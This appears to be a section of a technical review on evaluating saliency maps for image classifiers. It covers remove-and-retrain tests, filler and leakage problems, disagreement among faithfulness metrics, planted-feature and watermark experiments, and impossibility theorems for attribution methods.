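*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), a test meant to remove the filler's influence by training networks on images that contain it. ROAR makes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average color, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the maps scored the informative pixels highest, the new networks should be much less accurate. Hooker and colleagues trained five ResNet-50s for every setting, on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs.

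They first removed pixels at random. With 90% of the pixels gone, the original network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but retrained networks reached 63.53%. So the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, and the original network's accuracy fell largely because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

Removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered the retrained networks' accuracy no more than removing random pixels did, and usually less. An edge detector did at least as well as these methods. Averaging noisy maps with SmoothGrad didn't help, but squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why. They also didn't test any removal methods, so their results provide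 little evidence about occlusion, RISE or prediction difference analysis.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests the data more than the model. In the two-pixel images from earlier, the second pixel always equals the first and the classifier outputs the first, so a correct map marks the first pixel. If we remove that pixel from every image and retrain, the new classifier learns to use the second and is right every time, which makes the correct map look worthless. ROAR measures whether the removed pixels carried information about the class that the rest of the image lacks, not whether the original classifier used those pixels.

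Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the map explains, and that redundancy can make a good map score badly. They argue that an accuracy drop is still informative, and that testing several fractions should reveal redundant features because accuracy would fall suddenly when the last copy is removed. In their synthetic data, 4 of 16 features were informative, and with retraining, the worst possible ranking caused no drop until the other 12 were gone. Without retraining, the same ranking lowered accuracy early and looked fairly good. This is a fair demonstration that retraining removes filler artifacts, but it doesn't address the problem of copied pixels, and neighboring pixels in photographs are nearly copies of each other.

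ROAR also seems to favor smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better on CIFAR-10 than the method it introduces, but smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. A network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbors but can't fill in the solid holes left by a smoothed map, so smoothing can improve the score without adding information about the classifier. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) concludes that ROAR results partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the quality of the model or the map. It recommends reporting each map's total variation, a measure of roughness, next to its score.

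### Holes that reveal the class

Scattered holes can't fully explain ROAR's results, because random removal scatters its holes the most and still scored better than the gradient. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies another cause, which is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class even when its pixels are gone.

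The paper's example is a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good map marks the object, and ROAR replaces it with a plain color. The retrained network can then classify the image by which side the plain patch is on. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a very poor score.

Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after removal and filling. Rong and colleagues split the information that $x'$ contains about the class into three terms:

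$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The term $I(x'; C \mid M)$ is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. $I(M; C)$ is the information in the mask alone. The last term is the information the mask adds once the filled image is known. If the filler makes the holes obvious, this term is zero and doesn't offset the leak. In the example, with both sides equally common, the pixels contribute 0 bits and the mask 1 bit, so the retrained network can be right every time without any part of the object.

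Rong and colleagues found substantial leakage for popular methods on real images. This may partly explain why gradient maps did worse than random ones in ROAR, since the holes left by deleting a gradient map's top pixels partly trace the object, while random holes are unrelated to it.

Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), fills the holes by interpolating from nearby pixels and adds a little noise to make the holes hard to find. Rankings then depended much less on whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first. Retraining also made little difference, so they dropped it and saved up to 99% of the computing time. Without retraining, ROAD is a deletion test with a less visible filler. However, interpolation can rebuild much of a photograph when the missing pixels are scattered, as the control experiments with SEAMS showed. A method that marks scattered pixels may score badly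 on ROAD for that reason alone.

### When any missing pixel changes the class

Leakage makes a removal look too harmless, but filler can also make every removal look harmful. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. When they blacked out regions of photographs, ResNet-50 classified the images as mazes and crossword puzzles. The blacked-out regions also made the network's maps from LIME, a tool people use for debugging, inconsistent and no different from random ones.

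A deletion curve has the same problem, because the class score collapses no matter which pixels are removed first. Blücher and colleagues describe this as a limit on how much a map can improve on a random ranking. If removing pixels in random order gives an area under the curve of 0.1, even a perfect map can lower it by at most 0.1, since the area can't be negative. A random area of 0.6 leaves far more room to tell good maps from bad ones. With the harshest fillers they tried, random rankings beat established methods.

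The bias depends on how the network was trained as well as on the filler. Blücher and colleagues compared two networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture. The standard network's confidence dropped quickly when they replaced superpixels with the average color. The other network, trained with much heavier image distortion, kept high confidence in the right class even when most of the image was missing. This filler may be acceptable for one classifier and useless for another. Removing pixels at random, which needs no saliency map, shows whether it works for a given classifier.

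### Do the scores agree?

Even with a perfect filler, deletion and insertion can disagree, because deletion tests whether the classifier needs the marked pixels, while insertion tests whether those pixels are enough. Suppose that a classifier recognizes a bird from its head and breast together, or from its wing and tail together. A map that marks the head and breast scores well on insertion but poorly on deletion, because the wing and tail remain. A map that marks the head and wing scores well on deletion, because removing them breaks both pairs, but poorly on insertion, because neither pair is complete.

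| Marked regions | Class score with only these visible | Class score with these removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head and breast | 1 | 1 |
| Head and wing | 0 | 0 |

The map of the head and breast is perfect at preserving the class and useless at removing it, and the other map is the reverse. Neither result is a measurement error. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that this kind of reversal is possible for three common criteria. Two of them, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, correspond to the columns of the table. The third, infidelity, tests whether the sizes of the scores $\phi$ predict the change in the output $s$ when someone subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input:

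$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Any two of these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" leaves several choices open, and that these have to be made according to how the explanation will be used. That seems right for the bird, where insertion is the better choice for finding what is enough for the prediction and deletion for finding what would undo it.

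Scores can also disagree because they are unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed tests of reliability from psychology, treating each saliency method as a test and each image as a rater. They applied four saliency methods and an edge detector to a small CIFAR-10 network with 86% accuracy. They scored the maps by removing pixels in order, from either end of the ranking, and by correlating each pixel's saliency with the effect of removing that pixel alone. They replaced the removed pixels with either the average color or random colors. The scores varied greatly and depended on these choices. They ranked the methods inconsistently from one image to the next, and different scores did not measure the same underlying property. An average over thousands of images can still be stable, but a user can learn little from it about whether the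 map of a particular image is right.

Blücher and colleagues show that the ranking of saliency methods depends heavily on the set-up. They ranked five gradient and relevance-propagation methods and a random baseline in 40 set-ups, which combined five fillers, four superpixel sizes and two networks. Removing the most influential superpixels first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least influential first gave 23. In one comparison of three methods, integrated gradients came first when the filler came from random training images and last when it came from a diffusion model. A researcher could probably find a set-up that ranks a particular method first.

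They propose subtracting one area from the other, a measure they call symmetric relevance gain. With the same filler throughout, removing the least influential pixels first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, so the measure equals insertion minus deletion. In the dog example, map A scores 0.50 and map B 0.05. Across the 40 set-ups, the measure reduced the number of distinct rankings to 7, which differed only in the order of neighboring methods near the bottom.

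In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 methods with a wider range of fillers and found that the subtraction doesn't fully solve the problem. Deletion rankings for ResNet-50 changed a lot with the filler. They prove that this happens even for a linear classifier, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Replacing a pixel with zero lowers the output by the pixel's weight times its value, so gradient times input gives the best order. Adding random noise changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, so the plain gradient gives the best order. Averaging over more images would not remove this kind of disagreement.

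Insertion rankings were much steadier in their experiments, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts from pure filler, and 80% of the area under its curve built up while the images were still far from anything the network had seen in training. For deletion, 80% of the area came from the early steps, when most of the photograph was intact. Insertion may therefore reward whichever map makes the image recognizable in the fewest steps. Novello and colleagues prefer deletion for much the same reason. Sharper versions of their own maps did better on deletion, and *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) reports that insertion favored broader maps for networks that label every pixel.

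Picard and colleagues found that the fillers that removed the most information also pushed images furthest off-distribution, and that inpainting had the same trade-off. For most fillers, the network confidently predicted some class even when the filler had replaced the entire image. They suggest generating a filler for each network that keeps the output of its second-to-last layer close to zero. This improved the balance but ties the score more closely to that network.

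In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, however, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods and report the same trends with black, blur, noise and several other fillers. They used new measures, some of which track the difference between the probabilities of two classes, so their result doesn't contradict the findings on ordinary deletion. They criticize deletion and insertion for tracking only a single class, because a map can do well on both without showing why the classifier chose "sports car" over "convertible".

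The most recent comparisons still depend on such choices. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, lists the size of the removed regions, the filler and whether the evaluation follows the predicted class or the true one. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) used ROAD, where a lower score is better, to compare WaFR with seven other removal methods on 1000 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-50, WaFR scored 0.139, the next best method 0.148 and occlusion 0.266. On VGG, WaFR scored 0.114 and the runner-up 0.116, a difference that could be chance, and on one of two transformers another method came first. WaFR's large lead over occlusion is more believable than the ranking of the top methods. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have led to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

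### Boxes drawn by people

Localization scores avoid fillers by comparing the map with a box or outline that a person drew around the object. The pointing game counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes other versions, which keep only the pixels above a threshold and divide the area where they overlap the object by the total area covered by the pixels and the object.

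These scores take little compute and don't require running the classifier on altered images. But they penalize a method for correctly revealing that the classifier uses the background, as with the butterfly's leaf. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses the road as evidence for "car". Suppose that 60% of the evidence comes from the road and 40% from the car. A faithful map has 40% of its total score inside the box, while a map that highlights only the car, regardless of what the classifier uses, has 100% there.

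The same thing happens when the classifier uses only part of the object, which helps explain why FIDO lost to a fixed box in the center of the image.

Pointing game results also depend on how ties are handled. If several pixels share the highest score and a hit by any of them counts, a completely uniform map gets a perfect result. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* points this out and breaks ties at random instead. The choice of photographs matters even more, and results depend on their difficulty as much as on the quality of the maps. For ResNet-50, RISE hit the object 88.9% of the time on Pascal VOC but only 55.6% on COCO, another collection of labeled photographs, probably because COCO's objects are often smaller.

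A localization score is a fair test of faithfulness when there is separate evidence that the classifier uses the object and ignores the rest of the picture. That evidence is missing for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which can often predict the class from the background alone.

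## Tests in which the relevant pixels are known

Nobody knows exactly which pixels an ordinary ImageNet classifier uses, so some researchers build cases in which the answer is known. Some alter the network so that part of the image can't affect the output. Others alter the training data so that a network can reach high accuracy only by using a planted feature. A map is wrong if it marks the disconnected part of the image or misses the planted feature.

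### Networks that cannot see part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a VGG network that doesn't use the bottom of the image. They fixed at zero the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of its last 14 × 14 feature maps to the fully connected layer that follows. Some pixels beneath those rows still affect the output through the rows above, but the lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, have no effect. The network classifies 66.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this restriction.

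Each test image showed two objects of the same class, one in the blind area and one above it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues took the square root of the sum of squared scores in the blind area and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. A correct map gets 0, and a uniform one would get 0.49.

| Method | Stacked ImageNet photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
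| Score-CAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.517 | 0.558 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM makes this error because it gives each feature map a single weight. Suppose a feature map has an activation of 3 at both an upper and a lower position. The gradient of the class score is 2 at the upper position and 0 at the lower one, which is blocked. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1 and gives both positions a score of 3. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, so the scores are 6 and 0. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the error occurs on average in a small untrained network with more than 20 filters.

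Grad-CAM's maps changed in the randomization checks, so a map can depend on the network's weights and still mark pixels that can't affect the output. This error depends on the architecture. A ResNet averages each final feature map over all positions before the last layer, so the gradient is the same at every position and averaging it loses no information.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure the effect of a removal, but they spread the result over a whole feature map, which can assign importance to pixels in the blind area. Occlusion assigns none to a square that lies entirely in the blind area, since removing only ignored pixels never changes the output. Conditional Shapley values can be nonzero for ignored pixels, because both halves of the test image show the same class and the unseen object helps predict what belongs in the visible half.

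Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, included occlusion and RISE in a similar test called DiFull. They arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, passed each through the convolutional layers separately and computed the class score from only one of them. Two opposite corners show the same class, to detect methods that mark anything resembling it (*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, 2022, an earlier version of the study). The measure is the share of positive scores that falls in the correct quarter, so a uniform map gets 0.25.

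Occlusion did well on DiFull, while RISE did poorly on it and on the related grid tests. Occlusion's result is nearly guaranteed, since only occluding squares that cross a border can put credit in the wrong quarter. RISE's result probably comes from the constant offset in its scores. If irrelevant pixels score 0.4 because of the offset and the pixels in the correct quarter score 0.5, that quarter gets 0.5/(0.5 + 3 × 0.4), or 29% of the total.

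Disconnecting the photographs matters because an ordinary grid test can penalize a correct map. In one such grid containing two dog breeds, occlusion marked both dogs when explaining the score for one breed. Rao and colleagues point out that the second dog could have raised that score, since the breeds share features and the whole grid affects the output.

### Pasted objects

A disconnected region tests only whether a map highlights pixels the network does not use. To test whether the map also highlights what the network does use, researchers have to add something to the images that the network will learn to use. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, in every combination. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. The scene network was 94.0% accurate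 with the objects present and 95.5% accurate without them, so it relied on them little. The object network's accuracy fell to chance when the objects were removed.

The same pasted dog should therefore score higher in the object network's map than in the scene network's. Comparing two networks avoids having to decide how high a correct score should be. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the pixel-level methods, while guided backpropagation's maps hardly differed between the two networks.

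Yang and Kim also varied how informative the dog was. When every bamboo forest in the training data contained a dog and no other scene did, removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When at least seven of the ten scene classes contained dogs, removing it changed accuracy by no more than two points. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in its effect on accuracy, while those of the other pixel-level methods changed much less.

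In another test, the researchers adjusted a dog's pixels until adding it to a scene left the network's outputs almost unchanged. All the methods except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still gave the dog's area a much higher score once the dog was added, in over 80% of images. The test included no removal methods, but one that replaced the dog with the original scenery would correctly give it a score near zero.

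### Making sure the network uses the planted feature

A network may ignore a planted feature, even one that predicts the class perfectly. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tied the background to the class in pictures of dogs and birds, and concluded that the methods they tested could diagnose this spurious correlation. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate with the animal alone, the background alone or both. A map that marks the animal could therefore be correct. Cutting out the animal also leaves an animal-shaped hole, which can reveal the class even in the "background alone" images.

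Zhou and colleagues solved this problem by making an artifact the only feature that predicted the label. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species, replaced the labels with random ones and added the artifact to every image in one of the new classes. The artifact was blurring around the edges, a darkened center, a stripe of shifted colors, a stripe of noise or a watermark. Because the new labels were unrelated to the birds, a network with high accuracy had to be using the artifact. Of 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy.

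For these networks, nearly all of a map's total absolute score should lie in the area where the artifact can appear. That area covered 40% of the image on average, so a uniform map would have an average of 40% of its score there. The best method, GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values from gradients, averaged 69%. No method came consistently close to 100%, including LIME, the only removal method in the comparison.

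Sampling noise can sharply lower this percentage even when a map highlights the artifact correctly. Suppose LIME correctly gives the artifact's superpixel a coefficient of 0.5, while 49 other superpixels get random coefficients with an average size of 0.01. The map would look right, but the artifact would have only about half the total score. A low percentage can therefore come from many small errors or from missing the artifact entirely.

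The networks could also use the absence of an artifact as evidence for the other class. Zhou and colleagues found that maps were often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence. They point out that LIME can easily hide a watermark but cannot create one. Independent sampling could create one if the filler came from the same area of other training images, some of which have the watermark. An inpainting model trained on ordinary photographs would fill the area with more background.

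### A watermark on cats and dogs

A map may mark a planted watermark because the watermark stands out visually, whether or not the classifier relies on it. In an influential example of debugging with saliency maps, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mainly on pictures of horses. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

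The researchers took 4800 photographs of cats and 4800 of dogs, each 128 pixels square, and made three versions of the data. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark, a logo with text, covered part of the image in 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each. The third version had no watermarks. They trained a small convolutional network on each version, repeating this with five random starts and five ways of splitting the data.

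The table shows how well each network distinguished cats from dogs. Each figure is the percentage of cat-dog pairs that the network ranks correctly, so guessing gives 50.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded data | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced data | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

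The first network clearly used the watermark, since it did much worse when the watermark no longer indicated the class. The second network's accuracy hardly depended on the watermark. A saliency map useful for debugging should show this difference.

Clark and colleagues made maps of every test photograph with and without the watermark. They measured the relative importance of the watermarked area:

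$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{average absolute score of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average absolute score of all pixels}}$$

A value of 2 means the watermark's pixels score twice as high as the average pixel. The averages below are for integrated gradients and LRP-αβ, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, applied to photographs of cats.

| Network trained on | Integrated gradients: with watermark | Without | LRP-αβ: with watermark | Without |
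|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded data | 1.89 | 1.11 | 2.11 | 1.01 |
| Balanced data | 1.72 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 0.99 |
| No watermarks | 2.44 | 1.17 | 3.18 | 1.13 |

The maps from all three networks highlighted the watermark. An edge detector, which uses no network, scored 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it. Across the five methods tested, whether the photograph had a watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this score ($R^2$). Whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced data explained at most 3%. With all three networks included, the training data explained 8 to 31%, mainly because the watermark scored highest in maps from the network trained without watermarks.

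The 3% figure slightly understates how informative the maps are, because it includes photographs without a watermark and because most of the total variation comes from adding the watermark. For watermarked cats alone, the reported averages and standard errors imply that whether training was confounded or balanced explains about 11% of the variation for integrated gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. That is still too little to diagnose a network from one map. With integrated gradients, the two averages differ by 0.17, while individual photographs vary around each average with a standard deviation of about 0.24.

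The measure also ignores the signs of the scores. The watermark might get consistently positive scores for "dog" in a network that had learned to associate it with dogs, but a mix of positive and negative scores in a network trained on balanced data. The results therefore apply most directly to heat maps of absolute values, which also did badly in the randomization checks.

### Why bright watermarks score highly

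Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colors, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But for the networks trained on confounded or balanced data, integrated gradients now gave the area a lower score with the watermark than without it. GradientSHAP and LRP-ε, another form of relevance propagation, reversed in the same way for all three networks. LRP-αβ and deconvolution, which is related to guided backpropagation, still gave the watermark higher scores.

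The reversal is easiest to explain by the baseline, which was zero here. A bright watermark pixel with a value of 0.9 becomes 0.1 after inversion, so integrated gradients multiplies its average gradient by a number nine times smaller. Inverting the colors also changed what the zero baseline represents, from a black image to a white one. Integrated gradients therefore compared the bright mark with black in the first map and with white, which is much closer to it, in the second.

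A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the brightness of the whole image. The lightness channel received a larger share of the score in brighter images for every method except deconvolution, whether or not brightness was linked to the class in training.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend more on how much a feature stands out in the test image than on what the network learned. The experiment supports this for the absolute scores of these five methods on one type of small network. However, a feature can affect the output without carrying information about the class. The network trained without watermarks dropped from 89.8 to 87.1 on balanced data, so the unfamiliar watermark affected its output, and the watermark's high scores may be partly faithful.

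The balanced network could also have a reason to use the watermark. Suppose one pixel shows the animal's brightness $a$ plus the watermark's brightness $m$, and a second pixel shows only $m$. A network that subtracts the second from the first to recover $a$ uses the second pixel, even though that pixel contains no information about whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor and argue that marking it misleads someone looking for shortcuts. Marking it is still correct for someone who wants to know what the network computes.

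### What removal methods would do with the watermark

All five methods in the watermark experiment use backpropagation, so the result may not hold for occlusion, LIME, RISE or prediction difference analysis. Methods that use a fixed filler probably have some of the same problems. A black filler, like a black baseline, tends to favor bright watermarks.

The size of the removed region also matters. In the suppressor example, setting only the second pixel to zero changes the output from $a$ to $a + m$, but removing the watermark from both pixels leaves the output at $a$. A small sliding window could therefore assign the watermark high saliency even though the watermark has no effect on the output. Replacing the whole watermark with a good reconstruction of the fur beneath it would correctly show no effect.

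Every test photograph in this experiment has a copy without the watermark, which provides the perfect replacement for the watermarked pixels. Comparing a network's outputs for the two copies would directly measure the watermark's effect on each photograph. The data are therefore well suited to testing removal methods, and such tests could also show how much of the methods' error comes from imperfect inpainting.

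### Faults that nobody suspects

The clean copy is useful only to someone who already suspects the watermark. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that saliency maps and similar explanations can often confirm that a network relies on a misleading feature people already suspected, but seem to work poorly when the feature is unexpected.

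People may also fail to use the evidence in a map. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants couldn't identify defective networks from the maps and relied mainly on the networks' predictions. In the husky experiment of Ribeiro and colleagues, by contrast, LIME's maps led most students to notice snow. A faint watermark or a shift in color would be much harder to notice than snow, even in a correct map.

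### What scores that add up cannot reveal

The planted-feature tests cover particular networks and images. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, instead prove a limit for every method with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the output for the image minus the average output over the baseline, $\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.
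- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values with independent sampling have both properties. The theorem concerns how the output changes when one feature varies within some range around its actual value. It assumes that the feature can vary over a wider interval, and that some of the baseline's values lie in that interval but outside the range. It also assumes that the possible models include those that follow any given pattern inside the range and continue piecewise linearly outside it. Networks with rectifiers are flexible enough to satisfy this second assumption unless they are very small.

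For a sum of separate functions, the two properties together fix the score:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

The score depends on the function at the actual value and at the baseline values, but not on its slope near the actual value. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.5 and the baseline is black, or 0. Four functions show the problem:

| Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Behavior near 0.5 | Score |
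|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Flat | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Rising steeply | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Flat | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Rising steeply, after a dip | 0 |

A score of 0 doesn't show that the output is insensitive to small changes, and a score of 1 doesn't show that making the pixel brighter would raise the output. According to the theorem, if a test uses only the scores to decide between two kinds of behavior, its worst-case success rates for the two kinds can't add up to more than 1, which a coin flip achieves.

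This is a worst case over all the models allowed, and the methods might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, for a range of baselines, the score and the slope had opposite signs in 25 to 50% of cases. They then trained networks on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Shapley values and integrated gradients predicted the effects about as well as random guessing, and so did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. Their version of LIME added slight noise to the pixels instead of hiding superpixels, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary LIME maps.

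Several removal methods fall outside the theorem because their scores aren't complete. Occlusion and prediction difference analysis can give every part of a saturated object a score of zero, even though the output is far from the baseline output. RISE scores are averages that don't add up to the difference between these outputs, and LIME's coefficients need not add up to it. The optimized masks of Fong and Vedaldi select a region and don't divide up the output. Bilodeau and colleagues list RISE and these masks among methods that seem to work better in practice but lack a theory of when they are reliable. They expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional Shapley values but did not prove one.

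The theorem doesn't cover occlusion, but occlusion is still insensitive to the property the theorem concerns. Occlusion with a black filler gives the same four scores in the table, because it too compares the output at 0.5 only with the output at 0. The same limit applies to any method that shows the network only the original pixel or a fixed filler. These scores correctly describe the effect of replacing the pixel with black, but they don't measure the effect of changing it slightly.

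Changing the pixel and running the network answers the second question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether changing ten pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. The output of an ordinary image classifier can change much faster, and the number of runs needed then rises steeply.
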